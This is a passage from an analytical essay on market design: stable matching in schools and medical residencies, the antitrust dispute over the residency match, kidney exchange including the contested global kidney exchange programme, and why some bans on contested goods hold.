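If children i1 and i2 traded schools, both would get their first choice and i3 would still be at s3, so the trade looks like a Pareto improvement. But i3 also wanted s1, and he has higher priority there than i2, who would now have the seat. Economists call this justified envy, which occurs when a child prefers another child's school and has higher priority there.

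No other assignment avoids the difficulty. i1 has top priority at s1, so he will have justified envy unless he gets s1 or the one school he likes better, s2. For the same reason, i2 must get s2 or s1. Together they fill both schools, so i3 must go to s3. If i2 gets s1, i3 has justified envy, so i2 must get s2 and i1 must get s1. The algorithm produced this assignment, but i1 and i2 would both prefer to swap. An assignment is efficient if no change could help one child without hurting another, so the only assignment without justified envy here is inefficient. This is the kind of proof behind Li's example of the school official.

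An official must therefore decide what the priorities are for. i3 goes to s3 with or without the trade, so it harms him only in that he knows someone with a weaker claim has the seat he wanted. If his claim rests on living next door to s1, the district may think it worth protecting even though two students then miss their first choices. Protecting it seems harder to justify if it rests on a lottery number.

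Stability matters for a different reason in a hospital market. A hospital and a doctor who prefer each other to their assigned matches can make their own arrangement, whereas school s1 cannot independently offer student i3 a seat. The case against justified envy in schools is mostly about fairness, while the case for stability in hospital markets is a prediction that people will leave a clearinghouse if they can do better outside it.

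### The British matches

Britain tested that prediction by accident. By the late 1960s its medical students were getting hospital posts a year and a half before graduation, and a Royal Commission recommended a clearinghouse like the American one. The American medical literature did not explain how the clearinghouse turned lists into matches, so each region of the National Health Service invented its own method.

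The clearinghouses in Newcastle and Birmingham multiplied the rank a student gave a hospital by the rank the hospital gave the student, and made the matches with the smallest products first. A student and a hospital that ranked each other first had a product of one and were certain to be matched. If a student and a hospital rank each other second, and both have lost their first choices, their product is four. If the student's third choice ranks her first, that product is three, so the clearinghouse sends her there before it considers the hospital she preferred. The hospital can be matched with its own third choice in the same way, even though it and the student would both have preferred each other.

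A hospital and a student can prevent this by agreeing beforehand to list each other first. This happened in Newcastle, where by 1981 four-fifths of the lists contained a single name, clearly because the hospital and student had already agreed. Participation was compulsory, but by then the clearinghouse was mostly recording deals made in advance.

Roth compared the regional schemes in work he published in 1990 and 1991. His Nobel lecture gives the results.

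| Scheme | Stable? | Survived? |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (from 1969), Cardiff | Yes | Yes |
| Newcastle, Birmingham, Sheffield, Edinburgh (1967) | No | No |
| Cambridge, London Hospital | No | Yes |

Edinburgh is the most telling case, because the same region dropped an unstable method and kept a stable one. Unstable schemes lasted at Cambridge and the London Hospital, perhaps because each matched the students of one medical school to one hospital, where a consultant who hired early would have been cheating people he worked with every day. Some groups have also left stable matches, including law firms in Vancouver in 1995 and American gum specialists in 1997.

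Stability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a clearinghouse to survive. Roth thinks a clearinghouse needs one of three things: stable matches, real power to make people comply, or a market in which dealing early does participants more harm than good. Eight British schemes are also a very small sample, and the regions differed in ways that nobody recorded.

### Kagel and Roth's experiment

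Roth and John Kagel, an experimental economist, therefore built markets in which only the algorithm differed. *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* (2000) reported on six sessions with twelve people each, mostly students in Pittsburgh. Six played firms and six played workers, and half of each group were "high productivity". A high-productivity partner was worth about $15 and a low-productivity one about $5. Small private variations in these values gave each player a personal ranking of possible partners, and anyone without a partner earned nothing.

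Each market had three periods. A match in the first period cost each partner $2, a match in the second cost $1, and a match in the last cost nothing. The group did best if everyone waited, but a firm could make only one offer per period, so anyone who waited risked ending up unmatched.

Players first played ten markets with no clearinghouse, and these unravelled as expected. The average total cost of early matches rose from $5.46 per market in the first five to $7.74 in the next five. Kagel and Roth then ran fifteen more markets with a clearinghouse in the last period of each. Three sessions used Newcastle's method and three used deferred acceptance, with identical instructions.

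Early matching immediately fell a little under both mechanisms, since players knew only what the experimenters had told them about how well the new system worked. In the last five markets, though, early matches cost $1.74 per market under deferred acceptance and $6.14 under Newcastle's method. From the twentieth market onwards, high-productivity workers turned down every first-period offer under deferred acceptance but still accepted at least a third under Newcastle's method.

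The players' experience explains the difference. Some players who meant to match early failed to, and so learned how the clearinghouse would match them. Newcastle's method paired a high-productivity player with a low-productivity one 0.84 times per market, compared with 0.20 times under deferred acceptance. High-productivity players who had seen this happen went back to early deals. Kagel and Roth say the result holds only if the best players lose a lot from a bad partner relative to the cost of matching early. Under that condition, the experiment is good evidence that the algorithm alone can make a clearinghouse succeed or fail.

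### People a stable match can fail

In this experiment, when a high-productivity player got a low-productivity partner, the high-productivity player lost about $10 and the partner gained about $10, so the total stayed the same. Apart from saving the cost of early deals, then, the stable algorithm moved money from weaker players to stronger ones. A clearinghouse that has to keep its users will tend to favor the strong, because they can leave and the weak want them to stay. That is a good reason to expect stable matches to last, but someone who cares most about the worst-off may still dislike the result.

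Solving a problem at one stage of a market can also move it to another. The match ended congestion in offers, but electronic forms have since made it easier to apply. The law professor Eric Posner, in *Matching Markets and Labor Monopsony*, reports that the median student applied to 12 residency programmes in 1992, while the average student now applies to 78 and foreign applicants to 144. As each person applies more widely, the chance of success at any one programme falls, which is a reason to apply more widely still. Roth (2026), in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, agrees that the congestion has moved to applications and interviews. He notes that it has led to lawsuits, including one by a doctor who accuses the medical schools' association of using a monopoly on application forms to overcharge applicants.

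A more serious complaint is about pay, which Kagel and Roth could not address in their experiment because they had fixed the value of every match.

### Does the match hold down residents' pay?

In May 2002 Paul Jung and two other doctors brought a class action against the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which runs the match, and against several medical associations and teaching hospitals. They alleged that the match was a conspiracy to depress wages. First-year residents at the time earned about $35,700 a year, or roughly $10 an hour.

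Posner explains how a match could hold down salaries without anyone agreeing on a figure. A programme has to offer all its new residents the same salary, and nobody may bargain. Suppose two programmes each pay $60,000. Anne prefers programme A, but she would go to B for $70,000, and B would pay her that. She can't express this on her ranked list. B could attract her only by raising the salary of every resident it hires, which is probably not worth it, so Anne goes to A for $60,000. Someone else who prefers B loses a raise from A in the same way. Hospitals can also look up one another's salaries in a shared database.

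George Priest, a legal scholar, argued in 2010 that if hospitals had already held wages more or less fixed, an early offer was one of the few attractive things they could still give a student. On this view, the unravelling that Roth calls a market failure was a form of competition, and the clearinghouse ended it. Roth answered in 2012 that law firms also hire very early, in a market that Priest himself regarded as competitive. Posner doubts that example, because the big firms tend to copy the salaries of one leading firm, but he also thinks Priest claimed too much. An employer who hires early removes a candidate from the market before other employers start hiring, and this can do harm whether or not wages are fixed.

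In 2006, Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin modeled how the match could lower residents' pay. In their model, each hospital must set one salary before it knows whom it will get. Salaries end up lower and closer together than under competition, and the best residents lose most. Little efficiency is lost because residents still end up in roughly the right jobs, but hospitals gain money at residents' expense. Kojima replied in 2007 that the result need not hold when each hospital hires several residents, as real hospitals do.

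Roth's main evidence that the match does not lower wages is a comparison he and Muriel Niederle published in 2003, which found no difference in wages between medical specialties that use a match and those that do not. But the American Medical Association acknowledges that hospitals typically pay by year of training, not by specialty. A hospital with a single pay scale would pay matched and unmatched specialists the same even if the match had lowered the whole scale. The comparison therefore shows that leaving the match does not by itself raise a specialty's pay, but it does not show what would happen if no specialty used one.

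In 2015, Nikhil Agarwal used data on family-medicine residents to study why their pay is low. Residents want good training, and good programmes have few places, so applicants will accept less money to get in, and the low salary is partly a hidden tuition fee. Agarwal estimated that even in a competitive market without the match, salaries would still average at least $23,000 less than the value of the residents' work. He concluded that the shortage of places, rather than the match, was the likely cause of low pay. Orley Ashenfelter, the plaintiffs' economist, reportedly estimated that the match lowered pay by $40,000 a year, although Posner points out that the public version of Ashenfelter's report contains no such estimate.

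Agarwal's explanation fits the history better. In 1952 hospitals had 10,400 internships for 6,000 graduating American students, so a student who could bargain would have done well. In 2025 there were over 7,000 more active applicants than places, so free bargaining would help applicants much less. Ending the match would probably raise pay for a few sought-after residents, as Bulow and Levin's model suggests, and do little for the rest.

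The shortage of places also undermines the charge in the House staff's report that the match keeps thousands of qualified people out of medicine. In 2025 the match and the follow-up round for unmatched applicants filled all but about 165 of 43,237 places, so a different algorithm could have placed at most a small fraction of the more than 9,000 people still without one.

### The antitrust question

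The courts never decided whether the match was lawful. In February 2004 a federal judge let Jung's case go ahead against the NRMP and several other defendants. Two months later Congress, without holding hearings, added a clause to a pension bill that exempted residency matches from antitrust law, including for past conduct. The judge dismissed the case that August, remarking that the plaintiffs had "won a significant victory in court; Congress now has snatched it away."

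Roth later described the law as recognising that the match promotes competition. The law does state this, but it also stopped a court from hearing the evidence, so it doesn't strengthen the economic argument on either side.

Congress reopened the matter in 2025. A House subcommittee asked the NRMP and others for documents in March and held a hearing in May. In December, NRMP (2025) told the medical community that the inquiry rested on "significant misunderstandings". The House staff's report, published in March 2026, called the match a monopoly and urged Congress to consider ending the exemption. It compares residents' average pay of $66,712 in 2024 with a median of $132,050 for nurse practitioners. Residents, unlike nurse practitioners, pay for their training through their salaries, so the gap doesn't measure what the match costs them.

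Representative Victoria Spartz introduced a repeal bill in April 2025, and Senator Mike Lee introduced a companion in April 2026. According to his office's *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2026), the bill would leave the match in place but subject it to the same law as other hiring systems. In mid-2026 the House version was still in committee. The NRMP has continued to run matches, and announced in December 2026 that more doctors had taken part in its latest match for specialist fellowships.

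A ruling may come first in veterinary medicine, where interns and residents also go through a match. Congress wrote the 2004 exemption for graduate medical education. In March 2026, veterinary interns and residents filed a combined class action alleging that the match's organisers and several animal hospitals had suppressed their wages (MLex, *Consolidated US antitrust complaint filed against association for vets, hospitals*, 2026).

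Posner, who helped to bring one of the veterinary suits, thinks a court could fix a match without abolishing it, by ordering the organisers to allow salaries in the ranked lists. Anne could then state that an extra $10,000 would move programme B to the top of her list, B could offer that sum to her alone, and the clearinghouse could still look for a stable match.

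## Kidney exchange, at home and across borders

A court could order the organisers of the veterinary match to accept salaries in the ranked lists, but it could not order a similar change for kidneys, because American law forbids anyone to give or receive "valuable consideration" for one. Most other countries have similar bans. In his best-known work on a contested good, Roth takes the ban as given and asks how many more patients could get a kidney while it lasts.

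### Too few kidneys

Healthy people have two kidneys and can stay healthy with one, so transplants can come from living donors as well as dead ones, but there are too few of both. In July 2026 Roth told The New Bazaar that about 130,000 Americans develop kidney failure each year, while surgeons perform fewer than 30,000 kidney transplants, about 7,000 of them from living donors. The difference overstates the shortage somewhat, because many of the 130,000 are too old or too ill for surgery. Even without most of those people, the waiting list held nearly 100,000 in 2018, and the average wait for a dead donor's kidney was years, according to NBER's *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*.

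While they wait for a kidney, patients are usually on dialysis, in which a machine does part of the kidneys' work by filtering the blood. Roth puts average survival on dialysis at five years and says that a kidney from a living donor might last twenty. This comparison overstates the benefit of transplants, since surgeons choose the healthier patients, but the advantage itself is not in dispute. Ong and Kumar (2022), in *Kidney Paired Exchange*, write that a transplant improves both survival and quality of life, and that kidneys from living donors do better than those from dead donors.

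Transplants are also cheaper than dialysis. *The Ethics of the Global Kidney Exchange Program* (Minerva, Savulescu and Singer, 2019) cites an American estimate that dialysis costs about three times as much per year as a transplant. *Global Kidney Exchange* (Ambagtsheer, Haase-Kromwijk and colleagues, 2020), an appraisal by European transplant specialists, cites Dutch insurance claims in which a patient with a working transplant costs 14 to 19 per cent as much per year as one on dialysis. The Dutch gap is wider, probably because it leaves out the cost of the operation. On either estimate, an insurer that finds a kidney for a patient saves a lot of money.

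### Swaps and chains

Many patients have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but can't. According to Ong and Kumar, about one in three potential living donors is incompatible with the person they want to help.

A patient may be unable to take a willing donor's kidney because of blood type or antibodies. Type O kidneys can go to anyone, type A kidneys only to A and AB patients, type B kidneys only to B and AB patients, and type AB kidneys only to AB patients. In childbirth, a woman's immune system may develop antibodies against proteins that her child inherited from the father, and these would attack a kidney from the child or the father. Earlier transplants can also cause such antibodies. Doctors call patients with many of them highly sensitised.

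Suppose Maria has blood type A and her husband Paul, who wants to give her a kidney, has type B. In another family, Dev has type B and his sister Leela, who wants to give him a kidney, has type A. Neither donor can give to the patient they want to help, but Paul can give to Dev and Leela can give to Maria. If no antibodies interfere, both patients get a kidney and each donor gives one, as planned. Surgeons performed the first such exchange in 1991, years before Roth began working on the problem.

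Surgeons carry out all four operations at about the same time. If they took Paul's kidney on Monday and Leela's operation was due on Tuesday, Leela might change her mind or catch an infection after Dev had already received his kidney. Maria would then be worse off than before, because she would still need a kidney and Paul would have no spare kidney to offer another family. A contract can't protect her, since the ban makes a promise of a kidney tomorrow for a kidney today unenforceable, and no decent court would order Leela into surgery anyway. A swap among three pairs takes six operations and one among five takes ten, which few hospitals could manage at once.

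A donor with no particular patient in mind removes this constraint. Suppose Grace, who is type O, wants to give someone a kidney. In January she gives it to Maria. In March Paul gives his to Dev, and in June Leela gives hers to a patient in a third family. If Leela backs out, the third family loses that transplant, but its own donor still has two kidneys, so the family can look for another exchange. Each pair receives a kidney before it gives one, so a donor who backs out ends the chain but leaves no one worse off than when they joined. Chains can therefore run for months and grow long.

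Some patients remain very hard to match. *Global Kidney Chains*, a proposal for widening the pool, identifies two limits on the growth of kidney exchange: a shortage of type O donors and the large number of highly sensitised patients. Type O donors are scarce in exchanges because they can usually give to their own patients, so they have no need to join unless antibodies prevent the donation. Many type O patients do join, because they can receive only type O kidneys and their own donors are type A or B.

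Highly sensitised patients need a large pool of donors. If each donor has a 1 in 100 chance of suiting a patient, the chance that at least one of 50 donors suits her is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. With 500 donors it is over 99 per cent. These patients need a thicker market, in the last section's sense, than a hospital, or sometimes a country, can create alone.

### A trade without a price

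The law bars Paul from taking valuable consideration for his kidney, and a kidney for his wife is worth more to him than most sums of money, so it was unclear whether paired donation was legal. Congress removed the doubt in 2007 by exempting paired donation from the ban, but paying a donor remained illegal.

Roth thinks exchange avoids most of the repugnance because much of it is about poverty. He told The New Bazaar that people worry about coercing the poor, and that they would object much less if incomes were equal. In an exchange like Paul's, nobody gives up a kidney because they need money for rent. A rich patient with no willing donor can't buy a place in it, and the donor gives for the same reason he had when he hoped to give directly.

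Kidney exchange does not settle the argument over payment, since people on both sides can support it, as they could in the invented country. A swap is still a trade, because each side would refuse to give if it were not going to receive. Few people object to it, so opponents of payment seem to be troubled by money, or the inequality that money brings, rather than by trade in organs itself. The cross-border version discussed below separates money from inequality, since it keeps money out of the donor's hands but matches rich patients with poor ones.

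Exchange is also limited to patients who have somebody willing to give a kidney on their behalf, so it can't close a gap of the size Roth describes. A later section covers whether payment could.

### What hospitals keep for themselves

American kidney exchanges provided about 800 transplants a year when NBER reported on them in 2018. Even twice that number would be small beside a waiting list of nearly 100,000, but each transplant went to a patient whose own donor could not have provided it, and none required a change to the law on payment.

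Kidney exchange could have produced more transplants. National platforms search for matches among patients from many hospitals, but VoxEU reported that they arranged only about 400 transplants a year by 2014, and that hospitals arranged most exchanges internally. Many hospitals used no national platform, and others submitted only some of their patients. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* that fixing this fragmentation would raise the number of transplants by 30 to 63 per cent, which would mean roughly 240 to 500 more people a year if the base is 800.

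Suppose a hospital has two patient-donor pairs that can swap with each other. Elsewhere, one hard-to-match pair can swap only with the hospital's first pair, and another can swap only with its second. If the hospital arranges its own swap, two patients get kidneys. If it submits both pairs to a national platform, the platform can arrange two swaps and four patients get kidneys. The hospital's own patients do equally well either way, so it gains nothing by submitting them, and it has to deal with the platform's fees, paperwork and delay.

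Agarwal and colleagues trace the loss to two causes. Hospitals only partly consider the value of exchange to patients, and platforms reward hospitals poorly for the pairs they submit. If a platform treats every submission alike, a hospital has little reason to submit its easiest-to-match pairs, which other hospitals' patients need most. A better rule might give priority to hard-to-match patients at hospitals that submit easy-to-match pairs.

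The estimate comes from a model calibrated to American data, so it is less certain than a count of operations. Still, the problem resembles the one Roth found in the market for doctors, where employers and students dealt privately because they did better that way. It is harder to solve in kidney exchange because the patients who lose out are at other hospitals and will never know that a match for them existed.

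### Pooling patients across borders

Countries can fragment a pool just as hospitals can. In *Four international kidney exchange programs*, Roth (2026) reports a comparison that Xenia Klimentova and colleagues published in December 2025. Together, the four programmes had arranged more than 450 transplants, but they pooled their patients differently.

| Programme | Members | Population | Which pairs enter the joint pool |
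|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland | 29 million | All pairs |
| ANZKX | Australia, New Zealand | 33 million | All pairs |
| Czech-Austrian-Israeli | Czech Republic, Austria, Israel | 30 million | All pairs, except those that Austria and Israel manage to match locally |
| KEPSAT | Spain, Italy, Portugal | 118 million | Only pairs that national matching has left over |

KEPSAT covers more people than the other three combined but accounts for under 5 per cent of the cross-border exchanges. Its members match their easy pairs at home and then try to match their hard pairs with one another. Roth finds this ironic because the programme is apparently meant for hard-to-match patients, and such patients need partners who are easy to match.

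Four programmes are too few to prove that the pooling rule explains the difference. Spain, Italy and Portugal may differ from the others in how many living donors they have or how willing their hospitals are to take part. But the result is what we would expect from the example of the invented hospital, and the three countries could easily test the rule's effect by pooling everyone for a year.

Small countries have the most to gain from exchanging kidneys across borders. Roth went to the United Arab Emirates in connection with its first kidney exchange with Israel, in 2021. Each country has about ten million people, so a highly sensitised patient in either may have no match at home. The two governments had to overcome much more than medical obstacles, but both countries are rich, and nobody accused them of trafficking.

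### A couple from the Philippines

The dispute began with a married couple, Jose and Kristine Mamaril. Jose had kidney failure, and Kristine was willing and able to give him one of her kidneys, but they could afford neither a transplant nor regular dialysis. Michael Rees, the surgeon whose review of *Moral Economics* appeared earlier, works with the Alliance for Paired Donation, a charity that arranges exchanges. He proposed treating poverty as another form of incompatibility.

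In 2015 the couple travelled to the United States. An American who had no particular patient in mind gave Jose a kidney, and Kristine continued the chain by giving one of hers to another American. Bozek, Dunn and colleagues (2018), in *Complete Chain of the First Global Kidney Exchange Transplant*, report that the chain provided kidneys for Jose and eleven American patients. Philanthropists paid for the couple's care, and the Alliance put $50,000 in escrow to cover follow-up in the Philippines. The University of Toledo, where Rees works, announced the exchange as "Reverse Transplant Tourism". The name was perhaps not reassuring, because transplant tourism is the profession's term for rich patients travelling to buy poor people's kidneys. The idea soon became known as global kidney exchange.

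Rees and his colleagues intend insurers to take over the funding from philanthropists eventually. The insurer of an American patient who gets a kidney through the exchange would pay for the foreign pair's operations and later drugs out of what it saved on dialysis. Bozek, Ekwenna and colleagues (2019), in a conference abstract also called *Global Kidney Exchange*, reported that the programme had transplanted 29 American patients and saved insurers $5 million to $7 million, or about $170,000 to $240,000 per patient. Philanthropists had spent about $500,000, and some of the foreign pairs had paid part of their own costs.

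These savings are probably larger than what the foreign pairs contributed. The American who gave Jose a kidney would presumably have given it to somebody else, perhaps starting a chain without him, and some of the eleven later recipients would have found a kidney another way. The savings should be calculated by comparing the chains with and without the foreign couple. But even if only one American in three owed the transplant to the foreign pairs, the savings would be well over a million dollars, more than the charity spent.

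### Is free surgery a payment?

When Rees, Roth and their colleagues described the case in 2017, the *American Journal of Transplantation* published an editorial asking whether they were "walking a tightrope or blazing a trail". The transplant surgeons Francis Delmonico and Nancy Ascher then wrote a letter opposing the idea. Roth's *global kidney exchange and repugnance* (2017), which reproduces a reply by Roth, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec and others, quotes the letter as saying that ethical exchange with poor countries "is not feasible when the culture is so experienced with organ sales."

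Objections from official bodies in Europe followed in 2018. Minerva and colleagues quote the Council of Europe's committee on organ transplantation, which held that the poor couple receive "substantial payment in kind" for a kidney, and that this seemed to fit the definition of organ trafficking. The Declaration of Istanbul Custodian Group, which promotes an international statement against the organ trade, argued that the programme makes access to care depend on selling an organ. Roth writes in his book that the head of Spain's national transplant organisation called him an organ trafficker in print. He also writes that after a talk in Geneva, the World Health Organization's director of transplantation, a Spanish physician, objected to Jose's treatment. When Roth replied that Jose would otherwise have died, the director exclaimed, "He should be dead." Roth is the only source for this remark,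 and he takes the director to have meant that the Philippine health system should have decided Jose's care.

The charge of payment deserves more serious consideration than that remark suggests. In an ordinary American swap, Paul and Maria's insurance would pay for her transplant whoever the donor was, so they gain only a compatible kidney. The Mamarils already had a compatible kidney. They gained the surgery, which they got free because Kristine's kidney was useful to an American. Described this way, a poor family gave a kidney and received expensive medical care.

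Minerva and colleagues answer that every kidney exchange requires the patient to bring a donor, and nobody calls domestic exchanges selling. This seems to miss part of the objection, which concerns payment for the surgery rather than the swap. Their stronger answer is that the money pays for hospitals, drugs and aftercare, and the donor receives none of it. She gives a kidney so that her husband will live, and Paul gives his for the same kind of reason.

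The law does not settle the matter. Ambagtsheer and colleagues point out that international rules forbid "financial gain or comparable advantage" from the body but allow others to reimburse a donor's costs, including medical ones. Most of the bill in the Mamarils' case was for Jose, who was not a donor. Lawyers at the University of Minnesota approved the exchange. In the nine countries that had ratified the Council of Europe's trafficking convention by early 2020, a court might interpret "comparable advantage" more broadly and find such an exchange illegal.

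Roth, Marino and colleagues (2022), in *Criminal, Legal, and Ethical Kidney Donation and Transplantation*, object to treating these questions as one. They write that criminal transplants take place outside regular medical centres, and that the patients later arrive at ordinary hospitals with no records and often with life-threatening infections. Jose had his operation in a proper hospital, and doctors followed him and Kristine for more than three years. Their exchange may still be wrong, but "trafficking" is not an accurate word for it.

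Ambagtsheer and colleagues think the legal label matters less than whether global exchange would encourage trafficking or reduce it, which is the kind of question Roth asks about bans. They cite research suggesting that unequal access to transplants drives the illegal trade more than scarcity does. If so, a legal way for poor patients to get transplants might shrink the trade, but only if it reached many of them. Someone who rules out payment in principle would first have to decide whether free surgery for one's husband counts as payment, and that doesn't depend on trafficking rates.

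### Poverty, pressure and aftercare

The Custodian Group also called the programme exploitative, meaning that one side uses another's vulnerability for its own benefit and ends up with a larger share of the gain. Minerva and colleagues reply that each patient gets a kidney. The poorer patient arguably gains more, because he, unlike the American, could not have stayed on dialysis.

The same three philosophers recognise that equal gains do not rule out exploitation. They imagine Alysha, a farmer in Malawi who cannot afford the antibiotics that would save her child. A visitor from a rich country gives them to her on condition that she gives him a kidney. Both may gain enormously, but the visitor has taken unfair advantage of her poverty. They hold that global exchange differs because it removes the injustice of the poor couple's lack of medical care instead of profiting from it.

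An objector could reply that the visitor's antibiotics also remove Alysha's lack of them. In both cases a rich party could have helped without asking for anything in return. Philanthropists could have paid for Kristine to give her kidney directly to Jose, perhaps in Manila and for less money.

But Alysha had no wish to part with a kidney until the visitor demanded one, whereas Kristine had already decided to give hers. The condition made Alysha give up an organ, while Kristine had to make a long journey and give up the chance to donate to Jose directly. Rees and his colleagues make this point when they say that their programme "does not induce a donation". That reply works as long as the donors really are like Kristine. The condition also helps explain how the programme could grow, because it saves money on dialysis only if an American gets a kidney, and there has been no charity on this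 scale without those savings. The general theory of exploitation, to which a later section returns, bears on whether this is enough.

When Delmonico and Ascher mention cultures "experienced with organ sales", they are questioning whether the donors are like Kristine. Presumably they fear that where people sell kidneys, a broker could supply a patient with a paid "cousin" without the doctors noticing. A free transplant in America would be worth a great deal to such a broker. Roth, Krawiec and their co-authors answered that this was why they had started with a married couple. Their next pair were cousins from Mexico, whose doctor had signed the Declaration of Istanbul. Roth and his co-authors compared excluding poor countries altogether to refusing asylum to all refugees from certain places. That is a fair objection to a blanket exclusion, but it doesn't show that doctors could screen a thousand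 pairs as carefully as the first two.

Critics also complain that the programme selects poor people for their usefulness. Every exchange does this, since a pair joins a swap only if its donor is a match for someone else, but a global programme also requires that the pair be cheap enough to treat. Minerva and colleagues defend the preference for foreign pairs over uninsured Americans, arguing that the same money saves more lives abroad and that Americans with kidney failure are entitled to dialysis. They admit that the very poorest are left out. A patient who can't pay for dialysis at home will usually die before anyone finds a match, and Rees and his colleagues have suggested that charitable donors fund dialysis for such candidates.

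Donors may also feel they cannot refuse. A wife in any country is under some pressure to save her husband, but Minerva and colleagues concede that the pressure may be greater where the alternative is death rather than dialysis. They do not think this makes her choice invalid, since the benefit is greater too. Ambagtsheer and colleagues agree that coercion is a risk in all living donation and that being poor should not disqualify a donor. They add that nobody had studied how patients and donors felt about it, and that both are missing from the debate.

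Aftercare is the most practical worry. Rees and his colleagues expected the foreign patients to do somewhat worse in the first year than Americans, because they would go home to weaker health systems. Bozek, Ekwenna and colleagues report that none of the kidneys transplanted into foreign patients had failed, after up to 3.75 years, and that all the foreign donors had normal blood pressure and kidney function. These results are encouraging, but they cover very few people. Ambagtsheer and colleagues count 36 transplants in the programme by then, and 29 of those went to Americans, which leaves only seven, so a single failure would have cut the success rate to 86 per cent.

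Money for seven families is also easier to protect than money for thousands. Ambagtsheer and colleagues asked who manages the escrow accounts, who audits them, and what would stop officials or clinics from draining them in countries where corruption is common. They noted that researchers had repeatedly found people selling kidneys despite bans in the Philippines, Egypt, Bangladesh and India, often without proper care afterwards. They added that rich countries lose track of many of their own donors, and that hospitals there routinely accept relatives who fly in to give a kidney and fly home with no guarantee of follow-up. They proposed an independent international committee, perhaps under the WHO, with the power to screen hospitals, oversee the accounts and hear complaints.

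Minerva and colleagues would stop a programme that saves lives only if an objection to it were both valid and important enough to outweigh those lives. This standard suits people who weigh harms against lives, but not those who think some exchanges are wrong however many lives they save. Most of the practical objections, though, concern harms that can be weighed. Bad aftercare, stolen funds and donors falsely presented as cousins are good reasons to supervise a programme and to keep it small until the supervision works. They would be reasons to ban it only if the supervision kept failing.

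### Self-sufficiency

The objection with the most influence on policy is that each country should meet its own need for organs. *Striving to achieve a national self-sufficiency* (2011), a guest editorial in *Transplant International*, reported the WHO's call for every country to do this and added that countries could "no longer abdicate that responsibility". The idea makes sense as a response to transplant tourism. If rich countries cannot import kidneys from poor ones, they have to persuade their own citizens to donate, and poor countries can keep their surgeons and organs for their own patients. Critics of global exchange fear it would distract poorer countries from work such as collecting organs from dead donors or paying for the drugs that transplant patients need.

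A sale and an exchange affect self-sufficiency differently. When a rich patient buys a kidney in Manila, the Philippines has one kidney fewer. When the Mamarils took part in the chain, one kidney left the country and Jose came home with another. However large the programme became, the number going each way would be the same. The programme could still weaken local services if governments relied on American hospitals to treat their citizens, and seven pairs are too few to show whether that would happen. Ambagtsheer and colleagues found no evidence that it would. They thought successful transplants might improve the reputation of transplantation in the patients' countries, and Rees and his colleagues say they pay local hospitals to examine and care for patients.

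Ambagtsheer and colleagues ask why countries should be self-sufficient in organs when they trade almost everything else. One answer is that selling organs is contested in a way that selling wheat is not. That justifies special rules for sales but gives little reason to restrict swaps. Under self-sufficiency, a highly sensitised patient in a country of ten million may have no compatible donor.

A European research network on kidney exchange took a middle position, recommending that countries merge their pools with neighbours if they meet certain conditions. The partners should be at a similar level of economic development and share ethical and cultural values, their laws should give patients and donors certainty, and their patients should have comparable access to health care. Under these rules, Sweden can exchange kidneys with Denmark but not with the Philippines. This suggests that the network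 is concerned about inequality between countries rather than exchange across borders. The rules also exclude the patients who have the fewest alternatives.

There is a reasonable case for starting with exchanges closer to home. Ambagtsheer and colleagues note that many national programmes are small or badly run, and that Europe and the United States are already diverse enough to offer many more matches than they use. Better domestic pools would reduce the need for pairs from poor countries. That would help American patients but hurt people like Jose, who get surgery only because somebody in a rich country needs them for a match.

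### Cairo, Geneva and Brussels

In November 2025 the proponents tried to change minds in the profession. Roth (2025), in *International Transplant Week in Egypt, 2025*, announced a working group on regulated international collaboration, which he would chair in Cairo with Rees and Marleen Eijkholt of Leiden University Medical Centre. The following July, Roth told The New Bazaar that the group had drafted and voted on recommendations and that its members were submitting papers to medical journals. The first would endorse global kidney exchange and have 106 authors, including people who had only voted.

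Roth said openly that a long list of names would give cover to transplant professionals. He thinks many of them disagreed with the senior figures who condemned the idea but found it hard to say so. The list is limited evidence of what the profession thinks, because two of the programme's founders chaired the group and people who thought the programme was a form of trafficking were unlikely to join. It does show that the objectors don't speak for everyone. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons had already supported the programme in 2017.

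The WHO has been slower. Its executive board put off a global strategy on transplantation until the World Health Assembly of 2027, and Health Policy Watch's *WHO to Overhaul Global Emergency Care Strategy* attributes the delay to fears about ethics and trafficking. A draft was open for public comment until 31 August 2026, according to The Transplantation Society's *Transplantation Direct* (2026), and the board is due to consider the final version in January 2027.

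The principle of self-sufficiency has shifted a little. In a statement to the 2026 assembly, The Transplantation Society still called self-sufficiency the only ethical defence against transplant tourism, but asked for it at the national or "collaborative regional" level. The WHO's draft promotes bilateral, regional and international cooperation, according to comments published in August by the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026). ISHLT supported the draft and asked that transparency, audits and ethical oversight apply wherever organs or patients cross a border. Ambagtsheer and colleagues had asked for much the same six years earlier.

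Europe is meanwhile enlarging its own pools. The European Union is funding EURO-KEP, a project that began in November 2024 and aims to build on existing partnerships between national programmes. A German bill of 2024 would legalise kidney exchange in Germany and might let the country join cross-border programmes later. It would not admit compatible couples, although they often include the type O donors that exchange pools lack. A couple like the Mamarils, who needed an exchange only because they lacked money, would not qualify.

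## What bans do in practice

The ban on paying for kidneys makes them scarce, and kidney exchange gives patients a legal way to get one. Most contested goods have no such alternative, so people who want them must go without or get around the law. In *Moral Economics* Roth asks why some bans hold while others mostly create black markets, and whether a ban that people evade does more harm than legal sale would.

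### Drug dealers and hired killers

American courts send drug dealers and contract killers to prison for as long as they can, yet drugs are easy to buy and killers are hard to hire. In some recent years, drug overdoses have killed more than 100,000 Americans. According to SIEPR's *Sex, drugs & surrogacy*, more than 40 per cent of federal prisoners are serving drug sentences. Hired killers commit almost none of the country's roughly 20,000 murders a year.

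Roth's explanation is that bans, like markets, need social support. In a summary of his book posted in June, Roth (2026) imagines telling someone that he wants to buy heroin. The listener would be surprised but wouldn't call the police, and the police, if called, would say they were busy. If Roth said he wanted to hire a killer, the listener might well call, and the police would suggest sending him to a bar where a detective would pose as the killer.

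Roth himself says that hardly anybody approves of heroin, so "social support" for a ban must mean that ordinary people will act when they see someone break it, not just that they disapprove. A legislature could find this out before passing a ban by asking people whether they would report a neighbour for breaking it. If we judged support only by whether the ban had worked, we could not use support to explain why it worked or failed.

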